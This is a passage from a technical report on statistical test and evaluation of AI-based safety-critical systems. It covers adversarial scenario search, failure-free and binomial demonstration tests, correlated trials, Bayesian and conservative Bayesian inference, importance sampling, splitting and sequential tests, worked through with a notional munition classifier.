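Random sampling, given the same computing time as the search, found no near collisions in the two-aircraft encounters. In several of the failures that the search found, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the simulated five-second delay between ACAS X's first instruction and the start of the pilots' response. In one of these, a pilot told to climb therefore started the climb from below the other aircraft. Many other failures required flying so aggressive that Lee and colleagues judged them extremely unlikely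 in practice.

The three-aircraft search exposed a design problem in ACAS X, which coordinates aircraft in pairs. In rare cases, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and none moved out of the way. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it, which is good evidence that the search can find real faults. The problem also shows why groups of drones need to be tested as groups, since no test with two aircraft could have revealed it. But every extra vehicle enlarges the search. If an adversary has five choices for each vehicle at each of 50 steps, adding a second vehicle raises the number of possible paths from 5⁵⁰ to 5¹⁰⁰.

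The last two searches in the table ran two simulators side by side and rewarded the adversary when only one system failed. A weapons team could use the same method after retraining a classifier to look for scenes that the old version labels correctly and the new one mislabels.

### What a search can and cannot support

A search that finds no failures does not show that the component is safe. In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues' search ended without a near collision, and they could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. Corso and colleagues reply that confidence should grow as the search continues. This is reasonable, but a directed search provides no measure of how much it should grow. Testers could measure how well a search finds faults by planting known ones in a copy of the classifier and counting how many the search detects, although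 real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

The failures a search finds can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because the search favors difficult scenarios. The ACAS X search found near collisions in 18% of two-aircraft encounters. A later version of the system had a near-collision probability of about 0.017%, roughly a thousandth as high, in nearly six million ordinary simulated encounters. Similarly, 57% of the Keyport scenarios broke a safety rule in simulation, but most of them came from a search that concentrated on boundaries. The likelihoods in adaptive stress testing can rank two paths under the same model, but they don't give a failure rate either, because even the most likely path may account for little of the total risk.

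Counting distinct failures is also unreliable. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification tends to converge on one failure and leave others unexplored. Methods such as the one in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) estimate the probability of failure instead, and find individual failures in the process.

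Searches also exploit errors in the simulator. If an infrared scene generator draws bus windows too hot whenever the sun is low, a search for low margins will probably select low-sun scenes, and the failures it finds may not occur in reality. Even sound simulators leave things out. Lee and colleagues' model omitted sensor noise and early traffic warnings to pilots, so it made some sudden manoeuvres look more likely than they are.

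The best way to check the cases found in simulation is to replay them on a range. For the notional munition, testers could park a real bus at the heading and distance that the search found, add smoke, and fly the seeker past it at dusk without releasing a weapon. A few false labels would be enough to confirm the problem. Ten correct labels would be weaker evidence against it, since the error rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

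Replaying failures can't reveal the opposite error, in which the simulator makes a hard scene look easy and the search doesn't flag it. To find such scenes, testers also need live trials of scenarios that the simulator predicted would go well. RAPT's boundary pairs partly meet this need because each pair has one scenario from each side of a boundary, but both scenarios are close to that boundary, which the simulator already shows.

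A search can also miss failures that its score does not measure. For example, a search that minimises the distance between two drones may not detect that one of them has flown out of its authorised area. Mullins and colleagues let experts decide what to measure, but their later software could find boundaries in 66 measures at once, so engineers need not guess which ones matter. Some requirements are hard to score, such as the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, which are often vague. Johns Hopkins APL is developing a toolset that turns these rules into measures of how well uncrewed vessels follow them.

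Language models could help find unforeseen failures by turning accident reports or exercise logs into simulator files, including events that engineers had left out of the scenario space. Someone would still have to check that each scene was physically possible and decide what counted as failure. The mix of scenes would also reflect which events people write reports about, not how often those events happen.

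Developers will add the failures they find to the training data. This may fix the fault, but those scenarios are then no longer independent tests, because the network may have learned the particular scenes without learning to recognise buses at dusk. A new search of the retrained network is a better check, provided testers also keep some of the original failures out of training.

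## How many trials are needed to demonstrate a failure rate

Testers need a demonstration test to support a failure-rate claim at a stated confidence, because a scenario search can't give them a failure rate. In a demonstration test, they run a fixed number of trials drawn from the conditions of normal use and apply a pass rule that they set before seeing any results.

### The failure-free test

The simplest rule is that every trial must succeed. Suppose each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the result of another. Each trial then succeeds with probability 1 − p, and all n trials succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

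Testers can claim at least 90% reliability with 90% confidence if a munition completes 22 trials without a failure. A munition that fails one time in ten has a 9.8% chance (0.9²²) of doing this, and a less reliable one has a smaller chance. Twenty-one trials are too few because the chance is then 10.9%, above the 10% limit for 90% confidence.

In general, the claim "the failure probability is at most p" holds at confidence C when:

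(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Solving for n gives n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p). The notional classifier's limit is one false target in 1,000 presentations. At 95% confidence, this requires n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) = 2,994.2, so the classifier must complete 2,995 presentations of lorries and buses without a false target. The required number of trials at 95% confidence is approximately 3/p.

The number of clean presentations the classifier would need rises with the confidence level, from 693 at 50% to 1,609 at 80% and 4,603 at 99%. *DOT&E Reliability Course* (Avery, Bell and colleagues, 2016) describes 80% as the traditional level for testing the reliability of military systems. The car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components, according to Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report on driverless cars.

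Passing a test at 95% confidence does not mean that a classifier has a 95% probability of being good enough. Suppose a company submits many classifiers, all with an error rate of two in 1,000. About one in 400 would pass the 2,995-trial test by luck, and all of those would be unacceptable.

### Allowing some failures

A single false target fails the classifier under this rule, even if it comes on the last presentation. Testers can instead allow up to k failures and run more trials. The binomial distribution gives the probability of passing:

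P(pass) = Σ (n choose i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k

Here "n choose i" is the number of ways to pick which i of the n trials fail. Testers look for the smallest n that keeps this probability at or below 1 − C when p equals the limit. For 90% reliability at 90% confidence, allowing one failure raises the number of trials from 22 to 38. The classifier needs 4,742 presentations if one false target is allowed, 6,294 if two are allowed and 9,151 if four are allowed.

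All these plans give the buyer the same protection against a classifier that is exactly at the limit, which passes 5% of the time. They differ in how they treat good classifiers. An operating characteristic curve shows this by plotting the probability of passing against the true error rate. These are some points on the curves for two of the plans:

| True rate of false targets | Chance of passing with none allowed in 2,995 | Chance of passing with four allowed in 9,151 |
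|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 (the limit) | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 52% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 37% | 81% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 99.7% |

The consumer's risk is the probability of accepting a bad system, and the producer's risk is the probability of rejecting a good one. In defence contracts the consumer is the government and the producer is the contractor, as *Operating Characteristic Analysis for Reliability Growth Programs* (Ellner and Mioduski, 1992) explains for the US Army. A classifier whose true error rate is a third of the permitted maximum fails the 2,995-trial test about 63% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a true error rate of about one in 58,000, which is 1/58 of the permitted maximum.

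DOT&E's guidance note *Reliability Test Planning* sets no default for consumer's or producer's risk and says each programme should justify its own. Its example of a classical test plan is for a vehicle that must average 2,000 miles between failures and actually averages about 4,000. With a 10% consumer's risk, a test of 7,780 miles that allows one failure would reject this vehicle 58% of the time. Extending the test to 18,550 miles and allowing five failures would still reject it 32% of the time.

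Avery and colleagues warn against a rule of thumb that sets the length of a test at three times the required time between failures. At 80% confidence, such a test allows at most one failure, and a system twice as reliable as required would fail it about 45% of the time. Rejecting such a system also hurts the army, which goes without a weapon that works.

Testers need far fewer trials to show that a system is bad than to show that it is good. If a classifier produced three false targets in its first 100 presentations, they could stop testing, because a classifier exactly at the allowed error rate would produce three or more only about 0.015% of the time.

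A contractor who fails may retrain the network and try again, which resets the trial count to zero. Repeated attempts raise the consumer's risk. If five successive versions all have a failure rate exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Keeping the risk over five attempts below 5% would require about 99% confidence in each attempt, or 4,603 presentations without a failure.

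### Why 3,000 frames are not 3,000 trials

Suppose testers fly the seeker past a bus 30 times, recording 100 frames on each pass, and the classifier labels all 3,000 frames correctly. The testers could claim an error rate of at most 0.1% at 95% confidence only if the frames were independent trials. Neighbouring frames show the same bus in the same light against the same trees, so a classifier that gets one right will probably get the next one right too.

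Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If a test records n frames in passes of m frames each, the frames give about as much information as n/D independent trials, where D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The correlation between errors in two frames from the same pass is ρ, which is 0 if the frames are independent and 1 if all the frames in a pass are right or wrong together. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging m independent results divides the variance by m, but correlated results share some of their variation, which makes the variance of their average D times as large as it would be if they were independent.

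With 100 frames per pass and a correlation of 0.5, D is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so 3,000 frames are equivalent to about 59 independent trials. Fifty-nine trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/59), or about 5%. This is about 50 times the bound the testers would have claimed by counting each frame as an independent trial.

A faster camera would hardly help. As the number of frames per pass grows, each pass approaches the equivalent of 1/ρ independent trials, which is two in this example, so 30 passes can never provide more than 60 trials. Flipping or brightening the recorded images doesn't help either, because it adds frames without adding passes. Reaching 2,995 independent trials would take about 1,513 passes.

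The design effect is only an approximation for a record with no errors, because it describes the variance of an average. A standard alternative, the beta-binomial model, assumes each pass has its own error rate. With the same correlation, it gives a bound of about 1.9% instead of 5%. Testers also can't estimate ρ from a record with no errors, so they have to take it from earlier tests in which the classifier made errors.

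Counting whole passes avoids both problems. If 30 independent passes contain no errors, we can be 95% confident that at most 9.5% of all passes would contain an error, however correlated the frames within a pass are. This is another reason to define the notional requirement by presentations instead of frames.

Presentations can be correlated as well. A test range may have only a few buses, and testers may film them all on the same two afternoons. Suppose they present each of 30 vehicles 100 times. Even if the correlation between presentations of the same vehicle is only 0.05, the 3,000 presentations provide about as much information as 504 independent ones, and the bound is 0.6% instead of 0.1%. New vehicles, places and days therefore add more information than extra passes over the same bus.

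### The claim covers only the mix that testers sampled

The error rate in a demonstration test is a weighted average over conditions, Σ wⱼpⱼ, where wⱼ is the share of presentations in condition j and pⱼ is the error rate in that condition. The weights come from the test plan. The error rate in a war may be different if the conditions occur in different proportions.

Suppose the classifier errs only on buses seen from behind at dusk through smoke, which it always labels as targets. If this view accounts for one presentation in 5,000, the average error rate is 0.2 in 1,000, and the classifier has a 55% chance of passing the 2,995-trial test. In a campaign with many evening attacks through smoke, the same view might account for one presentation in 50. The error rate would then be 20 in 1,000, which is 20 times the limit, even though the network had not changed.

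Spreading the trials evenly does not solve this. With 2,995 presentations, each of the 576 non-target conditions would get about five. Five correct labels in one condition show only that the error rate there is below 45%, at 95% confidence. Demonstrating an error rate below one in 1,000 separately in every condition would take 576 × 2,995 presentations, or about 1.7 million.

Pooling results from different tests can also hide a failing condition. Suppose a classifier makes no errors on 9,051 laboratory images and produces four false targets in 100 live presentations. The combined record of four errors in 9,151 trials passes the plan in the table above, even though the error rate in the live trials was 4%. DOT&E tells programmes not to pool data from different test events into one average. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) suggested that the Pentagon require contractors'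 and developmental tests to document reliability across the full range of operating conditions.

Under the Department of Defense manual on operational testing, testers of AI enlarge the independent test dataset over time so that it covers the operational space "with statistical significance". This helps only if the new images come from conditions that the old ones missed and testers have a reasonable estimate of how common those conditions will be. They can base the estimate on intelligence and records of past campaigns, but an enemy who learns that the classifier struggles in smoke will use more of it, making the estimate too low.

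### Very low failure rates

Civil aviation's requirements are much stricter than the notional munition's. The best known is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Two papers from 1993 explain why testing alone can't demonstrate that software meets such a requirement.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

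They also checked two possible shortcuts. One, called reliability growth modelling, is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted a growth model to data from six programs and calculated how long it would take to find the last bug before each program reached the required level. The estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 inputs and their failures are independent, at least two fail together about three times in a million. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Measuring how often versions fail together requires as much testing as measuring the failure rate of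 the whole system. The same objection applies to a munition with three classifiers that vote, especially if developers train all three on the same images.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. In their model, someone with no prior opinion about a program who has seen it run for some time without failing should give it a 50% chance of running at least as long again without failing. A program that has run for a thousand hours without failing therefore has a 50% chance of lasting another thousand, and establishing the same chance for a billion hours would take a billion hours of failure-free testing.

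Littlewood and Strigini gave data from tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Engineers tend to find the most frequent faults first, so each later fix takes longer to reach and improves the system less. They added that a fix can introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to gain confidence in it except another long run without failures. Retraining a network is a more drastic change than most software fixes, because it can alter every parameter.

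Systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a month, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need only 16 days of testing to reach their one-in-a-billion level. A munition's classifier is a bit like this. It may classify only a few vehicles in its life, and a computer could run it on a million recorded presentations fairly quickly. Collecting a million independent, correctly labelled presentations that represent a war is harder.

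Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back at the debate after about 20 years. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but more of the doubt now concerned the test equipment and the oracle. They also explained that they had never set a fixed limit, such as one in 10,000, on how low a failure probability can be demonstrated, although other writers had commonly credited them with one. They had set none because the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available.

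Kalra and Paddock did the same kind of calculation for driverless cars. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To demonstrate a rate no higher than this at 95% confidence, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

A failure-free record is the best case. Other claims take much longer:

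| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Rate is no higher than for human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Estimate of the rate is within 20% of the true value | 8.8 billion miles | 51 million miles |
| Rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion miles | 65 million miles |

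Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015. Driverless taxi fleets have since driven far more, but much of that was in commercial service, after regulators had allowed them on the roads. Kalra and Paddock had expected something like this and recommended pilot studies and rules that regulators could revise as evidence came in.

### Munitions bought in small numbers

A missile can't gather evidence in daily use as a self-driving taxi does, because it sits in storage until a war, and a live shot destroys it and gives only one result. Twenty live shots without a failure show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 14%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take 2,995 shots without a failure, which is impossible for an army that buys 500 missiles.

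The classifier needs as many trials for a purchase of 50 missiles as for one of 5,000. Every missile carries the same network, and the trials sample the vehicles and scenes that the network might encounter, which do not depend on how many missiles the army buys. The cost of the trials per missile is therefore much higher for a small purchase. For a hardware fault such as a cracked circuit board, a small purchase slightly reduces the number of trials needed, because testers fire a larger share of the missiles.

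Testers can collect presentations more cheaply by carrying the seeker on an aircraft without releasing a weapon. At ten independent presentations an hour, 2,995 would take about 300 hours of flying, which is expensive but possible. At the same pace, demonstrating a rate of one false target in a million would take 34 years of continuous flight. These flights test only the classifier, so the programme still needs live shots to test the fuze, the motor and the final approach.

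Military requirements are often less strict than civil ones. Littlewood and Strigini explain that armed forces accept more risk from faults in return for advanced technology that protects them from the enemy. A well-funded test programme can demonstrate a limit of one in 1,000, but that limit still permits ten false targets in every 10,000 civilian vehicles the seeker examines.

Requirements can also be out of proportion to how a weapon is used. DOT&E gives the example of a bomb that must have a 99% chance of completing a two-hour flight under a fighter without a failure. If failures occur at a constant rate, the bomb must average 199 hours between failures, but no single bomb would fly for more than 50 hours. Demonstrating that average at 80% confidence would take about 320 hours of flight without a failure.

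According to Avery and colleagues, many operational tests are too small to assess requirements with adequate confidence and power, because of cost, schedule or untestable requirements. Some programmes respond by changing the requirement. One programme first required a tactical vehicle to average 6,600 miles between mission failures, although the vehicle it was replacing averaged about 1,200, and later reduced the requirement to 2,400. Other programmes combine data from live trials, earlier tests and simulation, often using Bayesian methods.

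A programme that does neither can still report the claim its trials support. For the notional munition, 20 shots without a failure and 600 independent presentations without a false target would support a failure rate below 14% for the whole weapon and a false-target rate below 0.5% for the classifier, each at 95% confidence. The official who decides whether to field the munition would then know that the classifier's false-target rate might be five times the maximum its requirement allows.

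## Estimating rare failures with fewer live trials

Testers need 2,995 live presentations without a failure to demonstrate that the notional classifier meets its limit. They need fewer if they also use earlier results or simulations, but each reduction depends on an assumption that a small live test can only partly check.

### Bayesian demonstration

Bayesian methods describe an unknown failure rate with a probability distribution. Testers start with a prior, which is the distribution before the live trials, and combine it with the results to get a posterior. For pass/fail trials, they usually choose a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), because the update is then simple addition. After n trials with k failures:

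Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

With a Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats all failure rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, testers need 2,994 presentations without a false target to be 95% sure that the classifier's failure rate is at most one in 1,000. If they already have 2,000 failure-free laboratory presentations and count each as equal to a live one, their prior is Beta(1, 2001). After n clean live presentations, the probability that the classifier meets the limit is 1 − 0.999^(2001 + n), which reaches 95% when n is 994.

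This assumes that the laboratory images were as hard to classify as live ones. Before any live trial, the Beta(1, 2001) prior already gives an 86% probability that the classifier meets the limit. If the laboratory images were too easy and the live error rate is really one in 1,000, the classifier has a 37% chance of completing 994 live presentations without an error, compared with a 5% chance for 2,995.

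Testers who doubt the laboratory images can discount them. If each image counts as a quarter of a live presentation, the 2,000 images count as 500, and testers still need 2,494 live presentations. They set the discount largely by judgement, because measuring the difference between laboratory and live error rates would itself take thousands of live trials.

The Pentagon's operational test office has sponsored research on such methods. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023) describes Bayesian approaches that combine simulation results with data from contractor, developmental, live-fire and operational tests. The center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) adds a software tool for testers but gives no figures for how many trials the tool has saved.

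### Conservative Bayesian inference

A beta prior assigns a probability to every range of failure rates, and an assessor can rarely justify that much detail. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) ask the assessor for only two statements. The first is that the failure rate has a probability θ of being no higher than ε, an engineering goal stricter than the limit p. The second is that the rate cannot be below some floor, since even perfect software runs on hardware that can break. They then use the prior least favourable to the system that is consistent with both statements.

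When there are no failures, the worst prior has only two points. It puts probability θ on ε, the highest rate that meets the goal, and the rest just above p, where an unacceptable system is hardest to detect. After n clean trials, the probability that the system meets the limit is at least:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For the notional classifier, with a goal of one false target in 10,000, this gives:

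| Prior confidence that the classifier meets the goal | Clean live presentations needed for 95% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

The method can therefore require more trials than the failure-free test. Zhao and colleagues found the same for driverless cars. By the classical calculation, showing that the cars match the human death rate takes 275 million miles without a death. With the method, it takes 69 million miles if the assessor starts out 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if the assessor starts out only 10% confident.

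If an assessor could say only that the classifier has an 86% chance of meeting the one-in-1,000 limit, trials would never raise that to 95%. The worst prior would put the 86% at the limit and the other 14% just above it, and no number of trials could separate the two. Beta(1, 2001) starts with the same 86% but needs only 994 trials, because it also puts a lot of probability on much lower failure rates, for which the assessor may have no evidence.

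Under this method, with 90% prior confidence and a floor of one in a million, a single false target raises the number of presentations required from 830 to about 7,660. The classical plan that allows one failure requires 4,742.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, extend the method to classifiers that make two types of error, false positives and false negatives. In one case, the assessor sets a floor for the total error rate but not for each type. After one error of a known type, confidence falls to zero and never recovers, because the assessor's statements don't rule out that a good classifier almost never makes that type of error. Setting a floor for each type solves this. If the log shows only that some error occurred, confidence can recover even without separate floors, so missing detail makes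 the classifier look better than it should. Munition testers should therefore record false targets and missed targets separately.

The method also applies to retraining. Suppose the first version of the classifier completed 830 clean presentations, and the assessor is 99% sure that a retrained version is no worse. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, the retrained version needs about 240 clean presentations of its own. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 2,190, which is more than the 830 it would need from scratch if the assessor were 90% confident that it met the goal.

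These calculations assume independent trials. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, adapt the method to trials whose results may depend on each other, such as repeated presentations of the same bus. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the worst prior depends on which measure is being calculated. An assessor who uses the worst prior for one measure, such as the average failure rate, to calculate another will get an answer that is too optimistic.

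### Importance sampling

Simulated trials are cheaper than live ones, but estimating the probability of a rare failure takes many of them. Plain simulation needs about 1/(μr²) runs to estimate a probability μ with relative error r. For a probability of one in 100,000 and an error of 10%, that is 10 million runs, which would take more than three years on one computer at ten seconds a run.

Importance sampling simulates dangerous scenes more often than they occur in use, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate:

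μ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here f is 1 if scene xᵢ causes a failure and 0 if it doesn't, p is the scene's probability in real use, and q is its probability in the simulation. Suppose thick smoke occurs in 1% of real scenes, and testers put it in half of 10,000 simulated scenes. Each failure in smoke then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If 50 smoky scenes and no clear ones cause a false target, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02/10,000, or one in 10,000. With smoke at its real frequency, 10,000 runs would produce one failure on average.

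The estimate is unbiased only if the program can draw every scene that might cause a failure. The estimate can also be unstable. In this example, clear scenes have a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, so one false target in a clear scene would triple the estimate.

Importance sampling has to account for all failures, not only the most likely one that adaptive stress testing looks for. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* compares several ways to choose the proposal distribution q, including a new method that trains a neural network to pick disturbances based on the aircraft's current state. Two of the tests used an aircraft collision-avoidance system and a model of the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance, with failure probabilities of about 2.2 and 6.6 in 100,000, respectively. The researchers estimated these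 reference values from 10 million plain simulations, then gave each method 50,000 runs and repeated the experiment ten times.

| Method | Average error, collision avoidance | Average error, F-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 54% | 74% |
| Cross-entropy method, ignoring the aircraft's state | 26% | 113% |
| Earlier reinforcement-learning method | 91% | 94% |
| New state-dependent method | 18% | 9% |

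The reinforcement-learning method underestimated both probabilities by 91% on average, so a tester relying on it would have thought failures were about a tenth as likely as they were. In another test, with a pendulum that could fall left or right, the cross-entropy method sampled falls in only one direction and underestimated the risk by about half. Neither aircraft test included a neural network that interprets images, and the collision-avoidance system had perfect information about the other aircraft.

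*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* tests a vision network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft's camera. The method varies the distance to the runway and the angle of descent in a flight simulator, and counts a missed runway as a failure. It fits a surrogate model to the results, then estimates the failure probability by evaluating the surrogate at 250,000 points instead of running the network at each one. The method's developers said in 2023 that they were using it to supplement the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

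The saving depends on the surrogate being accurate between the points that the program simulated. This is more plausible with two settings than with the 20 or more that might affect an infrared seeker. The surrogate could also miss failures confined to a small, isolated range of settings, even if the network fails there every time.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting replaces one very small probability with a product of larger ones. For the notional classifier, whose margin falls below zero when it mistakes a bus for a target, it works like this:

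1. Simulate 4,500 scenes, drawn as often as they would occur in use, and record the margins.
2. Keep the 450 scenes with the lowest margins. The highest margin among them becomes the first threshold.
3. Copy those scenes and make small random changes until there are 4,500 again. Reject changes that raise the margin above the threshold, and accept the others at rates that keep common scenes common and rare ones rare.
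4. Repeat with lower thresholds until the threshold reaches zero.

If a tenth of the scenes at each of five levels pass that level's threshold, the failure probability is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. With N scenes per level, each level adds (1 − 0.1)/(0.1N) = 9/N to the squared relative error, so five levels add 45/N. For a relative error of 10%, 45/N must equal 0.1², so N is 4,500 and the five levels take 22,500 runs in total instead of 10 million.

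That figure assumes that the scenes at each level are independent. But a modified copy resembles its original, so testers need extra runs to make the copies different enough. The method also relies on the margin falling gradually as scenes get closer to a failure. If an unusual paint pattern makes the classifier confidently wrong about a bus, while similar patterns leave the margin high, step 2 will probably discard the scenes closest to the failure.

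Corso and colleagues note that splitting handles large numbers of settings better than methods that need an explicit formula for q. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, combined splitting with importance sampling to test driving policies. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) uses temporal-logic robustness as the score, and its method beat plain simulation and two kinds of importance sampling on several driving requirements.

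### Correcting simulations with live trials

Testers can also run a small set of live trials, reproduce each one in the simulator, and use the differences to correct the results of a much larger set of simulations. Suppose the classifier labels 80 of 100 live presentations correctly, and 90 of the same 100 when testers recreate them in the simulator. In 10,000 other simulated presentations it gets 85% right. The simulator overstates accuracy by ten percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 85% − 10% = 75%. This is below the live result of 80% because the 100 live scenes were easier than average for the classifier in simulation.

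This is prediction-powered inference in its basic form. The method of control variates is similar, but multiplies the simulated results by a number β, which is close to zero when the simulator is a poor guide:

μ̂ = average of (F − βG) over n paired trials + average of βG over k extra simulations

F is the live result and G the simulated one. With the best choice of β, the variance is:

Var(μ̂) = (1/n) × [1 − ρ²k/(k + n)] × Var(F)

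The reduction in live trials depends on ρ, the correlation between live and simulated results. With a very large number of simulations, the reduction is 81% when ρ is 0.9, 25% when ρ is 0.5, and 1% when ρ is 0.1.

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested control variates on a self-driving car and a four-legged robot. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tested prediction-powered inference on a robot arm with two learned policies.

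| System and measure | Correlation | Live trials | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at intersections, closest distance to another vehicle | 0.995 | 138 | Matched 807 live trials |
| Four-legged robot, error in following speed commands | 0.07 | 200 | Almost none |
| Robot arm, policy trained on one object | 0.72 | 60 | Over 25% |
| Robot arm, general policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | 60 | Over 20% |
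| Robot arm, general policy, three starting positions | −0.05 | 60 | None |

The car's simulator reconstructed scenes from recorded drives, which probably helps explain the very high correlation. A simulator that builds infrared scenes from scratch may do much worse. The last two rows are for the same robot and simulator, so a good correlation in one set of conditions does not guarantee a good one in another.

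Badithela and colleagues also criticise the intervals that control variates produce. Those intervals depend on a variance estimated from a few live trials, and in one experiment they contained the true average less often as the number of simulations grew. Intervals from prediction-powered inference are valid for any number of trials, as long as testers draw the live scenes at random from the conditions of use.

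These methods estimate averages, and Luo and colleagues say their method may not capture safety-critical concerns. For a rare pass/fail event, the methods barely reduce the number of live trials needed. Suppose the classifier makes no errors in 300 live presentations or in their simulated copies. At 95% confidence, up to 1% of live presentations could still produce an error that the simulator doesn't reproduce. Showing that such errors occur in no more than one presentation in 1,000 takes 2,995 paired trials, as many live trials as testing without a simulator. The methods are more useful for continuous measures such as miss distance.

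### Sequential tests

A sequential test saves trials by letting testers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Abraham Wald's rule, from the 1940s, compares two possible failure rates: p₀, which is clearly good, and p₁, which is just unacceptable. After n trials with k failures, testers calculate how much better p₁ explains the results than p₀ does:

L = (p₁/p₀)ᵏ × [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ⁻ᵏ

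Testers reject the system if L reaches (1 − β)/α, accept it if L falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise run another trial. α is the risk of rejecting a good system, and β is the risk of accepting a bad one.

For the notional classifier, let p₀ be one in 10,000, p₁ be one in 1,000, and both risks be 5%. Testers then reject the classifier if L rises to 19 and accept it if L falls to 1/19. Each presentation without an error lowers L by about 0.09%, and each false target multiplies it by ten. The classifier passes after 3,270 presentations without an error. One false target delays passing by about 2,560 presentations, and the classifier fails if two occur in the first 1,846.

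A fixed-size test with at most a 5% risk of wrongly passing or wrongly failing a classifier would take 6,294 presentations and allow up to two false targets. The sequential test takes about 4,200 presentations on average if the true error rate is one in 10,000, and about 2,500 if it is one in 1,000. A classifier that errs once in 100 presentations fails the sequential test after about 200.

This saving depends on independent trials and constant conditions. If testers present the easy daytime scenes first, the classifier may pass before they reach the night scenes, so they need to randomise the order. For a classifier that makes no mistakes, the test also can't be much shorter than a fixed one, and in this example it is slightly longer than the failure-free test.

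### When the simulator is wrong

The main objection to rare-event simulation is that an inaccurate simulator can give a precise but wrong estimate. Suppose splitting gives a false-target rate of one in 100,000, within 10%. If there is a 10% chance that the simulator omits something that raises the true rate to one in 500, the expected rate is about 21 in 100,000, or 21 times the estimate. Running more simulations would not reduce this gap.

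Testers can correct the simulator with live trials. This works for average performance but fails for rare errors, since the notional classifier would need 2,995 paired trials.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) offer a different reply in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, which was partly funded by the US Air Force Research Laboratory. They build a model that allows a range of error probabilities for the vision system, and calculate an upper limit on the chance of an unsafe run. They then use data from a new environment to calculate the probability that the system's error rates there fall within the model's ranges. A tester can therefore report a safety figure together with the probability that the model behind it applies. They demonstrated the method on two simple problems, a synthetic navigation task and a simulated car climbing a hill.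 The method still needs enough data from the new environment to estimate the system's error rates there.

Uncertainty about a simulator is generally hard to quantify. A 2023 review by the Acquisition Innovation Research Center found that basic techniques work well when the probability distributions are known. It is much harder to measure uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, or to separate a model's own errors from uncertainty about its inputs. The researchers planned a case study with a sonar that searches for unexploded ordnance buried in the seabed near shore.

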